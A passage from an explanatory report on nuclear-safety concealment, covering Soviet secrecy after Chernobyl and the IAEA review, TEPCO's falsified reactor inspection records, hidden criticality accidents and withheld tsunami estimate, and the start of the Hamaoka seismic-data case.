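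Other protocols record decisions about where people lived and what they ate. In June officials allowed children and pregnant women to return to 237 settlements where the expected first-year dose was up to 10 rem, at least thirty times normal background. In August officials had about 10,000 tonnes of contaminated meat in cold storage and expected another 30,000. They recommended distributing the meat across the country and mixing one part with ten parts of clean meat in sausages and tins. This lowered the dose to any one consumer but exposed people far from Ukraine without their knowledge.

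The authorities' most harmful omission was probably failing to warn people promptly about milk. Cows grazing on contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. The iodine's radioactivity halves every eight days, so a warning is most useful in the first weeks. A Soviet prosecutor later told Yaroshinskaya that about 160,000 children under seven had lived in the zone with the most iodine, and that 17 per cent of them had received thyroid doses above 100 rem. Thyroid cancer in people exposed as children became the accident's clearest long-term effect on public health.

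### The account given in Vienna

From 25 to 29 August 1986, Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote up the results the following week in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1.

The Soviet delegation disclosed a great deal. It described the test, the approximate course of the explosion and the reactor's positive void coefficient. It estimated a release of about 50 million curies, with an uncertainty of 50 per cent either way, and reported 203 cases of acute radiation sickness. It also estimated that individual doses across the population of the European Soviet Union would add up to about 2 million person-sieverts over 50 to 70 years. At the risk factor then in use, about 1.25 per cent per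 sievert, that implied some 25,000 fatal cancers. The government volunteered this dose estimate, which suggests it was not trying to minimise the disaster in every respect.

The Soviet delegation was much less candid about the cause. It blamed an improbable series of violations by the operators and did not disclose the control rods' positive scram effect, which the designers had known about since 1983. In its revised 1992 report, INSAG-7, INSAG wrote that its first account would have been different if the Soviet side had revealed this effect. Several of the supposed violations also turned out not to be violations.

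| What INSAG-1 reported in 1986 | What INSAG-7 concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts of heat | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| The staff broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency core cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| The staff blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
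| The staff ran the reactor with too little absorbing power from its control rods | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised, but the staff did not know why |

Soviet experts told INSAG about the 700-megawatt rule orally in the week after the meeting. But on 3 July Shcherbina had told the Politburo that such a limit was "now" in force, listing it among the responses to the accident. The experts may have confused the old rules with the new ones, or their listeners may have misunderstood them. Either way, INSAG accused the operators of breaking a rule that did not exist when they ran the test.

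In its revised report of 1992, INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group, still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". They had started the test at 200 megawatts although the plan called for at least 700, and had changed the procedure on the spot when they could not reach the planned level. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, thought even this report was unfair. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected its claim that the cooling water had been too close to boiling as it entered the core, and said he had written to the IAEA about this error in 1987. He had a personal interest, having gone to prison for his part in the accident, but his technical objection does not depend on it.

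### Why foreign experts believed it

INSAG's members later wrote that they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to construct alternatives. They had a week to write their report and lacked the documents to check which rules had applied at the plant. They did warn that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. INSAG-1 praises the Soviet presentation as "frank and open", and the delegation's openness about the consequences probably also made its account of the cause more credible.

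Foreign nuclear companies and agencies also had a reason to welcome the emphasis on human error. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western spokesmen were trying to persuade an anxious public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. They could point to the RBMK's unusual design and to reckless Soviet operators, neither of which cast doubt on Western reactors.

Western analysts soon discovered the omission because the delegation had also supplied figures for the positions of the control rods and the distribution of power in the core just before the explosion. When the analysts put these figures into their own models, some could not reproduce a power surge as fast as the published one. They looked for another source of reactivity and found it in the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987.

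### What the leadership knew before Vienna

The omission is hard to attribute to ignorance. At the Politburo's session of 3 July, seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, Shcherbina told the leaders that the operators' mistakes were the main cause of the accident but that the reactor also had serious flaws. He said steam affected its power twice as much as the designers had projected, and the control rods could make matters worse as they began to enter the core. His experts had concluded that the RBMK would be "ostracized" if international inspectors examined it.

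Others at the meeting were blunter. Legasov said that the reactor's weak point had been known for 15 years. Gennady Shasharin, a deputy energy minister, admitted knowing that the reactor was unreliable, but said this would not appear in the papers because of resistance from the scientific establishment. Bryukhanov, the plant's director, told Gorbachev that he had not known the reason for the rule on control rods, or that something similar had happened at Leningrad in 1975. The leaders had therefore been told directly that he lacked essential safety information.

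Gorbachev concluded that the staff had caused the accident but that the reactor's design explained its scale. On 19 July the Politburo publicly blamed gross negligence and announced that those responsible would stand trial (Los Angeles Times, 1986). *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), which the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy prepared for the IAEA in Vienna, drew on the conclusions of Shcherbina's commission. A later Soviet inquiry found that the papers for the IAEA omitted design defects that reports to the commission had described by early June.

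The minutes suggest several motives that are difficult to separate. Gorbachev worried that the accident discredited Soviet science and technology. Yegor Ligachev, another Politburo member, congratulated his colleagues on preventing panic and thought that the West wanted to use the disaster against them. Fear of panic can help explain why the April announcements were vague, but not why a technical paper for specialists was selective four months later.

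A wish to protect the designers better explains the Vienna omission. Efim Slavsky, whose ministry was responsible for the RBMK, called it a good, durable reactor and blamed the experiment. When his deputy insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules, Gorbachev accused him of defending his professional pride. Aleksandrov, who led the institute that advised on the design, was also president of the Academy of Sciences.

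The other RBMKs gave the whole government a reason to go along with the concealment. A representative of the nuclear regulator said they made up 40 per cent of the country's nuclear plants. When Shasharin said the oldest units would have to close, Gorbachev dismissed the idea as not serious. The leaders chose to modify the existing reactors and finish six more. It would have been awkward to keep them running while telling the world that their emergency shutdown system could contribute to an explosion.

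There is also good evidence that Gorbachev wanted more openness than his predecessors. He told the Politburo to inform the IAEA and the world honestly, and said that only specifically military information should stay secret. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, asked whether they were now supposed to present lies to the IAEA, since foreigners had already modelled the accident. The government had denied the Kyshtym accident for three decades, so a detailed public account of Chernobyl within four months was a remarkable change. But the delegation was most open about facts that other countries could measure, such as fallout, and disclosed the least about what Soviet designers had known before the accident.

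### The Convention on Early Notification

The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Irish Statute Book has the full text under the same title.

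A state must report an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. It must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. Under these rules, the Soviet Union would have had to warn its neighbours by 27 April at the latest, when Ryzhkov knew that the cloud was over Vilnius.

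The convention lets the state where the accident happened decide first whether a release could be significant abroad. It provides for no inspections to check that decision, and a state can opt out of binding dispute settlement. Notification is voluntary for accidents without effects across a border. The convention also does not require a state to inform its own population, so it would not have obliged Soviet officials to tell residents of Pripyat or Kyiv anything.

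The convention would also not cover most of the earlier Soviet secrets. The contamination that experts traced after Chernobyl's channel burst in 1982 stayed inside the Soviet Union, and the discovery about the control rods at Ignalina involved no release. An operator who found a similar defect today would have no duty under the convention to report it.

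## TEPCO's falsified inspection records and hidden accidents

From the late 1980s, TEPCO engineers hid many cracks in the steel inside their reactors from the Japanese government. The company had 17 boiling water reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plants. In September 2002 it published a list of what its staff had hidden at each reactor, and how.

### The core shroud and self-imposed inspections

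The core shroud of a boiling water reactor is a steel cylinder around the fuel. Water flows down outside it, turns at the bottom and rises through the fuel, where it boils. Kobayashi's *Trouble hiding of Atomic Power Plant* describes it as a stack of short cylinders welded together. The shroud helps support the core and, in an accident, keeps water around the fuel.

Shrouds crack mainly through stress corrosion, which requires a vulnerable steel, tension in the metal and corrosive water. Welding leaves tension in the steel as it cools, and the hot reactor water contains some oxygen, which makes it corrosive. Over several years, a crack can spread along a weld until it runs most of the way around the cylindrical shroud. TEPCO later used 316L, a steel that engineers thought was less vulnerable, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that it cracked too.

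Japanese law required a periodic inspection of each reactor about once a year, and government inspectors attended some of the tests. During the shutdowns for these inspections, operators also examined shrouds and other internal parts in what they called self-imposed inspections. Operators had agreed with the authorities to do these, but the law didn't require them. TEPCO hired General Electric (GE), the American company that had designed the reactors, to do much of this work. The regulator, part of the trade ministry, depended on TEPCO to report GE's findings.

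### How TEPCO hid the defects

An internal committee compared GE's English documents with TEPCO's files and interviewed around 70 people, about 50 of them employees. According to TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002), the committee examined 29 suspected cases and judged 16 improper. The table in TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* shows that nine of the 16 involved core shrouds.

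Inspection reports often existed in two versions. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3 in 1994, inspectors found several cracks, some running almost all the way around the shroud. The English report mentioned the cracks, but the Japanese one did not. TEPCO did not tell the ministry about them, and it replaced the shroud in 1997. According to *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, published by the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, TEPCO had described such replacements as preventive.

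TEPCO also falsified the dates it discovered defects. In September 1996, it found cracks at Daiichi Unit 1 in the pipes of a jet pump, which circulates water through the core, but told the ministry it had found them in November. At Fukushima Daini Unit 3, it confirmed shroud cracks in May 2001 but reported that it had detected them on 6 July. Nuclear Engineering International's article on the scandal still placed the discovery in July.

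In 1993, inspectors at Daiichi Unit 1 found a crack in a core spray sparger, a pipe that sprays water onto the fuel in an emergency. TEPCO had four clamps fitted over the pipe and painted black so that nobody would notice them. It replaced the clamps at a later inspection and did not report the crack until 1999, when it again gave a false date.

TEPCO's concealment at Daiichi Unit 2 grew more elaborate over time. In 1994 the company reported one set of shroud cracks but did not report others it found there. In 1998 the ministry sent inspectors after receiving an anonymous tip about the cracks. Before they checked the records, TEPCO asked for the cracks to be deleted from the English report to match the Japanese one. Staff also hid the cracks from the inspectors by placing a metal plate at the base of the stand holding the old shroud.

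Contractors altered data for TEPCO in other cases. In 1992, inspectors at Daiichi Unit 4 found a crack in the housing of an instrument inside the core. When TEPCO reported it in 1997, it asked the plant's manufacturer to revise the old data to fit the new account, then made further changes to hide the revision. At Daini Unit 1, TEPCO asked GE for data sheets that gave 1995 as the date of welds made in 1993.

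The other 13 cases show how much depended on who decided which problems mattered. The committee cleared several cases of worn jet pump parts because the wear did not affect the pumps and TEPCO had therefore judged a report unnecessary. That judgment may have been correct, but staff had used much the same reasoning when they hid cracks. The table's explanation for a cracked pipe at Daiichi Unit 6 is about worn wedges and was apparently copied from another entry.

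The regulator's preliminary count was similar. According to the Japan Times, the regulator found no problem in 14 of the 29 cases, possible failures to meet technical requirements in six, neglect or falsification in five, and a poor attitude to safety in four.

### Air injected during leak tests

In late September 2002, newspapers reported a different kind of falsification at Daiichi Unit 1, in leak tests of the containment. In these tests, staff fill the containment with pressurized air and measure how fast the air escapes. If air leaks out at a rate L and someone secretly pumps more in at a rate A, the instruments show a leak of only L − A.

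During the 1991 test, the pressure would not hold. Five TEPCO employees decided to inject compressed air and ordered workers from Hitachi, the contractor, to do it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 1992 engineers traced a leak to a valve, and TEPCO staff had Hitachi workers seal a pipe near it. The pressure still did not settle, so they injected air again. TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team*, by five outside lawyers, adds that the air came through two of the plant's ordinary air systems and that workers repaired the valve during the next periodic inspection.

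The law required these tests, and government inspectors attended them. The regulator therefore treated the falsification as illegal and ordered the reactor shut down for a year. TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight others, and Hitachi cut its president's pay.

The lawyers found no fraud in TEPCO's other leak tests. For most of those, more than 200 in all, they reviewed reports by TEPCO and surveys by the manufacturer. They could judge whether these documents looked sound, but did not investigate each test as closely as those of 1991 and 1992.

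### The informant and the two-year delay

The investigation began with a letter that a former employee of GE's Japanese subsidiary wrote to the trade ministry on 3 July 2000. Giving his real name and address, he alleged that TEPCO had falsified reports about cracks in Daiichi Unit 1's steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it leaves the reactor. According to the Government of Japan's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2004), this was the first allegation made under a reporting system that the government had created a month earlier.

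The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked it to check. TEPCO soon replied that it could not confirm the problem, and inspectors who visited the reactor in September found nothing. On 25 December, the ministry sent TEPCO documents with the informant's signature, along with records of his conversations with officials, which included his name. Unnamed sources told The Japan Times about this disclosure and said it broke government policy on protecting informants.

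According to CNIC, the regulator later said part of the delay was due to its need to protect him. This is a weak excuse, because the regulator had given TEPCO his name within six months. He had already left the contractor, which limited what TEPCO could do to him, but anyone still working at a plant had good reason to worry about making a similar report.

TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* describes more than a year of letters and meetings after that. In January 2001, a new body within the ministry, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), took over the case. In June, NISA suggested that TEPCO ask GE about the dryer. GE answered in July that the man who had been in charge had left the company. The government later blamed the age of the events and poor record-keeping. TEPCO had destroyed some records a year after the inspections, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities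 drawn into inspection scandal*, but GE still had copies.

TEPCO kept concealing problems during the investigation. It gave the false date for the cracks at Daini Unit 3 in the summer of 2001. That October, NISA asked for reports on TEPCO's plans for inspecting shrouds, and TEPCO left out signs of cracks it had already found at three reactors.

On 10 May 2002, GE told TEPCO that it had found 24 more suspicious cases in its files. The number rose to 26 in June, and TEPCO learned that NISA had asked GE for the details. TEPCO set up an internal committee on 30 May but did not outline the new cases to NISA until 7 August. In the meantime, TEPCO restarted two reactors without checking two of the reported faults, one of them a crack, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco put reactors back on line despite reports of over 20 faults* (2002).

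NISA published the 29 cases on the evening of 29 August 2002, but the list covered only work that GE had done. On 20 September, TEPCO reported eight further cases of cracks, in cooling-water circulation pipes that Toshiba and Hitachi had inspected. Chubu Electric, Tohoku Electric and the Japan Atomic Power Company had also left cracks unreported.

NISA concluded that these other companies had not falsified their self-imposed inspection records. In 2003 the regulator also admitted that it had seen signs of shroud cracks at Chubu's Hamaoka Unit 4 in 2001 but failed to recognise them, according to The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003).

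### Resignations and shutdowns

On 2 September 2002, before the internal investigation had finished, TEPCO announced that five senior figures would resign. They were chairman Hiroshi Araki, president Nobuya Minami, executive vice president for nuclear power Toshiaki Enomoto, and two counsellors. Local governments withdrew their consent for TEPCO to load fuel containing plutonium.

After the revelations about the leak tests, NISA asked TEPCO to test all its containments. In April 2003, with these and other additional checks under way, all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were out of service. Japan's nuclear plants had produced more than 80 per cent of their maximum output each year from 1995 to 2001, but in the year to March 2004 they produced 59.7 per cent.

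The reactors did not restart as soon as they passed the technical checks. Kuroda (2004), who worked in TEPCO's communications department, recalled in *Lesson Learned from TEPCO Nuclear Power Scandal* that local officials said they would not accept the restart of even a technically safe reactor until they trusted the company again. By mid-August 2003, when electricity demand was highest, only five reactors were running, and TEPCO was buying power from other companies and asking customers to save electricity.

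### TEPCO's explanation

TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants*, the internal committee's account, says maintenance staff and their managers felt a strong responsibility to finish the periodic inspection and restart their reactor on time. Reporting a problem to the regulator could delay the restart, because the rules did not clearly say which problems had to be reported and officials took a long time to approve new repair methods.

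Staff also feared a strong public reaction to any problem at a nuclear plant. They were confident that they understood nuclear power better than anyone else, and came to believe that they did not have to report defects that did not affect safety. They removed such defects and repairs from the records to avoid arguments about whether they should have reported them. Later they falsified dates to keep the records consistent. Internal audits failed to stop them, and the nuclear division was so closed and uniform that its members could not easily object.

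The committee held the nuclear sections and their top management responsible rather than the individual maintenance workers, who had followed precedent even when they felt that something was wrong. This explanation is plausible for a large organisation, but it was reported by TEPCO itself and is convenient for the company, because it spreads the blame and puts part of it on the rules.

CNIC emphasised commercial pressure, saying that falsifications increased around 1994, when Japanese companies began shortening their inspections after seeing short shutdowns succeed in the United States. This timing fits many of the shroud cases, but several other cases in TEPCO's table are older. Staff falsified the date for the steam dryer in 1989 and faked the first leak test in 1991, so shorter shutdowns cannot have started the practice.

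### The as-new rule

TEPCO's complaint about the rules has outside support. Kobayashi, an engineering professor at Yokohama National University, explains that a government standard, Notification 501, set requirements for the design and manufacture of reactor equipment. The authorities also applied it to equipment already in use, so that equipment had to stay as good as new.

This makes sense in a factory, where a manufacturer can repair or replace a bad weld before delivery. But cracks are a normal result of years of service, and many are harmless. Under the Japanese rule, an operator who found a crack of any size had, in principle, to repair or replace the part. The official position was also that the choice of steel and water chemistry had solved the problem of stress corrosion, and Kobayashi thinks this gave engineers another reason to hide it.

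American engineers had used a different method since 1972, when their code for reactor components included rules for evaluating flaws. The operator measures a crack, estimates how fast it will grow and calculates whether the part will still be strong enough at the end of the next operating period. For example, if a crack is 6 millimetres deep and grows by 2 millimetres a year, the reactor may run for another year provided the part would be safe with a crack of 8 millimetres, plus a margin for error.

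Several countries, including the United States, Sweden and Germany, found shroud cracks in the early 1990s, and the cracks became a public issue there. An American operator could report a crack without necessarily having to replace the part. Japanese engineers hid the cracks they found, which also deprived the ministry of evidence that its rule did not work.

Japan's mechanical engineers published a similar standard in 2000, and a government committee backed its use in July 2002, a few weeks before the scandal became public. The law changed that December, and the new system began in October 2003. Companies now had a legal duty to carry out their own inspections, evaluate cracks and report the results, except for defects too small to need evaluation. They also faced tougher penalties for withholding information.

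CNIC called this a relaxation of safety standards and wrote that a reactor could now run with cracks half the circumference of its shroud. The new rule does allow defects that the old one prohibited, but reactors had run with cracked shrouds under the old rule anyway. The new rule at least required someone to measure the cracks and justify keeping the reactor running.

The as-new rule does not explain all of the falsification. Staff also faked leak test results when the containment was losing too much air, a problem unrelated to harmless cracks in old steel.

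### Whether the defects threatened safety

TEPCO, GE and NISA all concluded that the 29 cases posed no serious threat to safety. CNIC objected that NISA had relied on TEPCO's own calculations. This was a reasonable concern in August 2002, but the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, then did its own investigation and found NISA's evaluation of the cracks adequate. The cracks caused no accidents, and the engineers were probably right that most of them were harmless.

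It is less clear that they had good enough grounds for thinking so at the time. According to TEPCO's table, nobody reviewed in detail the cracks in the shrouds it replaced at four Daiichi reactors, although some cracks went almost all the way around. In 2002, TEPCO restarted two reactors before it had given NISA the final safety analysis of the suspect equipment still in use. If the analysis had found the defects unsafe, the reactors would already have been running with them.

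NISA also reached its first verdict a month before the falsified leak tests became known. The falsification hid a weakness in equipment that people near the plant would have depended on in an accident. TEPCO found the leaking valve in 1992 and workers later repaired it, but in the meantime the reactor ran with a containment that had passed its test only because of extra air.

### The disclosures of 2006 and 2007

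In 2002, TEPCO promised more transparency and better audits. That November, TEPCO's *Submission of interim report concerning comprehensive checks* (2002) stated that a wider examination had found no new fraud that might violate technical regulations or reporting duties. According to CNIC, the reports power companies submitted that month covered only self-imposed inspections from the previous three years.

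Older cases came to light from 2006 onward. In January TEPCO announced that Toshiba had falsified data for a coolant flow meter at Daiichi Unit 6. In November NISA ordered all power companies to search their records for past misconduct. The immediate cause of the order was mishandled data on hydroelectric dams, according to World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* (2007).

On 31 January 2007, TEPCO admitted 199 falsifications and other irregularities related to government inspections between 1977 and 2002, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco must probe 199 plant check coverups* (2007). They affected 13 of its 17 reactors, and 52 of the irregularities concerned emergency cooling, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Eradicate power companies' fraud in evading inspection of nuclear power plants* (2007), an editorial from the Communist Party's newspaper. In 1992, for example,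 an emergency cooling pump at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa failed during a government inspection, and staff faked its test run. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reported that TEPCO would probably escape punishment because the three-year time limit had passed.

TEPCO admitted to more incidents in March and April. Staff had omitted a 1992 emergency shutdown and the 1995 breakdown of a backup diesel generator from the records. At Fukushima Daini Unit 4 in 1988, workers broke part of the machinery that moves a control rod. TEPCO should have told the government before installing a spare, but it installed one secretly. It then had Hitachi make another part with the same production number so the stock of spares would match the records, according to Japan Press Weekly (2007).

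TEPCO said this time that passing the inspections had become the objective, as quoted in CNIC's *Not Again*. This explains the leak tests and the broken pump better than the belief that harmless defects don't need to be reported.

### Criticality at Fukushima and Shika

The most serious disclosures concerned reactors that had started up when they should have been shut down. In a boiling water reactor, water pressure moves the control rods, which enter the core from below. If staff set the valves on this system wrongly during an inspection, rods can slide out of the core.

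At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3, five control rods slipped out during an inspection on 2 November 1978. At about 3 a.m., the night-shift operator noticed an abnormally high neutron reading, which indicates a chain reaction, but did not suspect that rods had moved. At about 8 a.m., a member of the next shift checked the rods and found that they had slipped out. Staff had them back in place at around 10:30 a.m.

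The reactor was probably critical for up to seven and a half hours. The operators rewrote the plant's daily log to hide the accident, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007). TEPCO disclosed it in March 2007, 28 years later. The company had to reconstruct the events from testimony and surviving data, and said only that criticality was extremely likely.

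Hokuriku Electric, a smaller company, had a similar accident at Shika Unit 1 on 18 June 1999. Staff were preparing to test the shutdown system when three of the 89 rods moved out of position, and the reactor was critical for 15 minutes. The lids of both the reactor vessel and the containment were off, according to White's *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up*. Hokuriku said temperatures rose only slightly and nothing else happened. But if the power had risen much further, neither lid would have been there to hold back steam and radioactive material.

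The plant's manager decided not to tell the government, and the company falsified records to hide the accident. Construction of Shika's second reactor was due to start two months later, and Hokuriku feared a delay. The company stayed silent even after September 1999, when a criticality accident at the JCO uranium plant in Tokai drew national attention to this danger. Hokuriku announced its own accident on 15 March 2007, and NISA ordered it to shut down the reactor the same day. NISA rated the accident at level 2 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events.

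Slipping rods were a recurring problem, as the dates in World Nuclear News' *Tepco reveals series of past incidents* and the accounts of Shika show:

| Date | Reactor | Did it become critical? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1978 | Fukushima Daiichi 3 | Very probably, for up to 7.5 hours |
| February 1979 | Fukushima Daiichi 5 | No |
| September 1980 | Fukushima Daiichi 2 | No |
| June 1993 | Fukushima Daini 3 | No |
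| June 1999 | Shika 1 | Yes, for 15 minutes |
| April 2000 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1 | No |

Chubu Electric and Tohoku Electric also admitted that rods had slipped at their plants. After the 1993 incident, TEPCO changed its operating procedure but did not tell other plants about the incident or the change, according to Japan Press Weekly (2007). The trade ministry and the Atomic Energy Commission, the government's advisory body on nuclear policy, thought sharing such experience could have prevented the accident at Shika.

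They were probably right, because the companies traced the incidents to the same kind of mistake with valves, and a warning would have taken little effort. TEPCO itself might have benefited, since rods slipped again at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa seven years after the company had changed the procedure. Japanese companies helped to run WANO's centre in Tokyo, which existed to spread this kind of information, but the centre could not warn others about incidents that its members did not share.

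By the end of March 2007, Japan's power companies had reported 97 cases of irregularity and concealment at nuclear plants. NISA nevertheless concluded in April that its new inspection system was working, because nobody had reported any unlawful falsification since October 2003. The Atomic Energy Commission repeated this reasoning in *Toward Recovery of the Public's Confidence in Efforts to Assure the Safety* (2007) and regarded the further measures NISA planned as appropriate.

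The new legal duties and penalties may well have discouraged falsification, but three and a half years without a report was weak evidence that they had. Hokuriku had kept its accident secret for nearly eight years, and TEPCO had kept its own secret for 28. The new rules on cracks also did little about unfavourable forecasts, such as the tsunami estimate that TEPCO's engineers produced in 2008.

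## Hazard estimates withheld or manipulated at Fukushima and Hamaoka

An estimate of the worst earthquake or tsunami that a plant may face is much harder to check than the record of a crack, which a second inspector can measure again. Engineers derive the estimate from choices such as which faults to include, how large an earthquake each could produce, how deep it would start and how much the ground under the plant would amplify the shaking. Experts can reasonably disagree about all of these, and nobody can test the estimate until a large earthquake happens.

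The choices made in estimating seismic hazard can change the result a great deal. In August 2009 an earthquake shook the ground at Unit 5 of Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant nearly three times as strongly as the ground at Units 1 to 4. In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for CNIC, Kamisawa (2026) attributes the difference to a soft structure under Unit 5. Chubu later used a design basis ground motion (the strongest shaking that a plant must withstand) of 1,200 gal for the older units and 2,000 gal for Unit 5. A gal is an acceleration of one centimetre per second squared, so 1,200 gal is somewhat more than the acceleration of gravity.

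Outsiders usually see the final estimate and a description of the method, but not the calculations the engineers tried and discarded. Even inside the company, few people may understand these calculations. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, suggested in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that such specialised work may lead to misconduct because colleagues cannot oversee it.

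### TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami

In July 2002, a Japanese government body for earthquake research warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-eastern coast, and put the probability at about 20 per cent within 30 years. Such earthquakes had struck further north and south, but none had been recorded off Fukushima. TEPCO had prepared its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres.

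In 2006 the regulator, NISA, told operators to re-examine their plants under new earthquake guidelines, which also covered tsunamis. TEPCO's engineers had to decide whether to account for the earthquake the government had warned about. They had a subsidiary model the 1896 Sanriku earthquake, which had caused a devastating tsunami, as if it had struck farther south, in the part of the trench off Fukushima. In March 2008 the subsidiary reported that the water could rise to 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

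The engineers presented this result in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. They also looked into a sea wall, which would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. On 31 July Muto decided not to adopt the estimate for the time being. TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and meanwhile use the society's existing method, which gave a much lower tsunami height.

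Muto's superior, Ichiro Takekuro, also learned of the estimate. In February 2009, the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, attended a meeting where a manager mentioned that some people were predicting a tsunami of about 14 metres. TEPCO built no sea wall and did not waterproof the buildings that housed its emergency power equipment.

In 2009 TEPCO told NISA about a different estimate, of about 9 metres, based on an earthquake in the year 869. It gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure only on 7 March 2011, nearly three years after Muto had seen it. Four days later, the tsunami flooded the area around Units 1 to 4 to between 11.5 and 15.5 metres above sea level. TEPCO called the tsunami larger than anything it could have assumed. The public did not learn about the 2008 calculation until August 2011.

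### The inquiries and the courts

Two official inquiries reported in July 2012. The commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. It also found that the industry had come to dominate its regulator. The government's investigation committee concluded that TEPCO had not treated the estimate as a real danger, and criticised NISA for not pressing for protective measures when it heard about the 9-metre estimate.

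Public prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' review panel overruled them. Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto went on trial for professional negligence resulting in death and injury, mainly over hospital patients who died during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019 and the High Court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025.

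In July 2022, in a civil suit brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The judges thought the government's warning was reliable enough to require action and believed that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami, and the shareholders appealed.

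In a separate case in June 2022, the Supreme Court had ruled by three votes to one that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that the actual earthquake was far larger than the one in the 2008 calculation and that the water came from a different direction, so a wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one.

### Doubt about the model

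These courts mostly asked whether the executives had to act on the estimate and whether acting would have helped. Whether TEPCO should have shown the estimate to the regulator sooner is a different question.

TEPCO had respectable reasons for doubting the model. The government body that issued the warning rated its confidence in the earthquake's location and probability as fairly low, and another government council left the scenario out of its disaster planning. An engineer could honestly have thought it made no sense to spend tens of billions of yen on an earthquake with no precedent off Fukushima. Asking a professional society for its opinion was also a normal step, and TEPCO's staff discussed their approach with several academics. But evidence in the court cases showed that Japan Atomic Power, which ran a plant further down the coast, had taken the same warning seriously enough to protect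 some of its buildings.

Although TEPCO's doubts about the 15.7-metre result were a reason to delay building a wall, they were a poor reason to withhold the result from NISA. TEPCO could have reported it in 2008 and explained why it did not believe it. NISA might well have agreed to wait, given how little it did about the 9-metre estimate, but it would have decided knowing what TEPCO knew. TEPCO could reply that the calculation was provisional and that its report on the re-examination was not yet due.

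TEPCO's internal handling of the estimate makes this defence less convincing. Slides for a meeting at the plant in September 2008 described tsunami countermeasures as unavoidable, and the organisers planned to collect the slides afterwards because the information was sensitive. Nobody has shown that TEPCO falsified the estimate. The evidence is consistent with TEPCO using delay to conceal it, though the company's doubts about the figure were probably sincere.

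### The 20 waves at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's case is less ambiguous, because the company told its regulator it had done one calculation when it had done another. Hamaoka, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, is Chubu's only nuclear plant. It stands on the coast above the zone where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. In 2011 the government asked Chubu to shut down the plant's three remaining reactors, Units 1 and 2 having already closed permanently.

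Chubu built a sea wall 22 metres high. It applied in February 2014 to restart Unit 4 and in June 2015 to restart Unit 3. After about nine years of review, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which had replaced NISA after the Fukushima disaster, broadly accepted the figure of 1,200 gal in September 2023.

Part of the application relied on simulated earthquakes. Engineers simulate a large earthquake by adding together many copies of a small earthquake's waves, each released from a different patch of the fault. Random numbers determine where in each patch the waves start and their timing. Two runs for the same fault therefore produce different shaking, as two real earthquakes on that fault would.

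At a review meeting in January 2019, Chubu told the NRA that it dealt with this randomness by generating 20 waves for each case and using the one closest to their average as the "representative wave". The comparison used each wave's response spectrum, which shows how strongly the shaking would move structures that sway at different speeds. Chubu submitted 225 representative waves.

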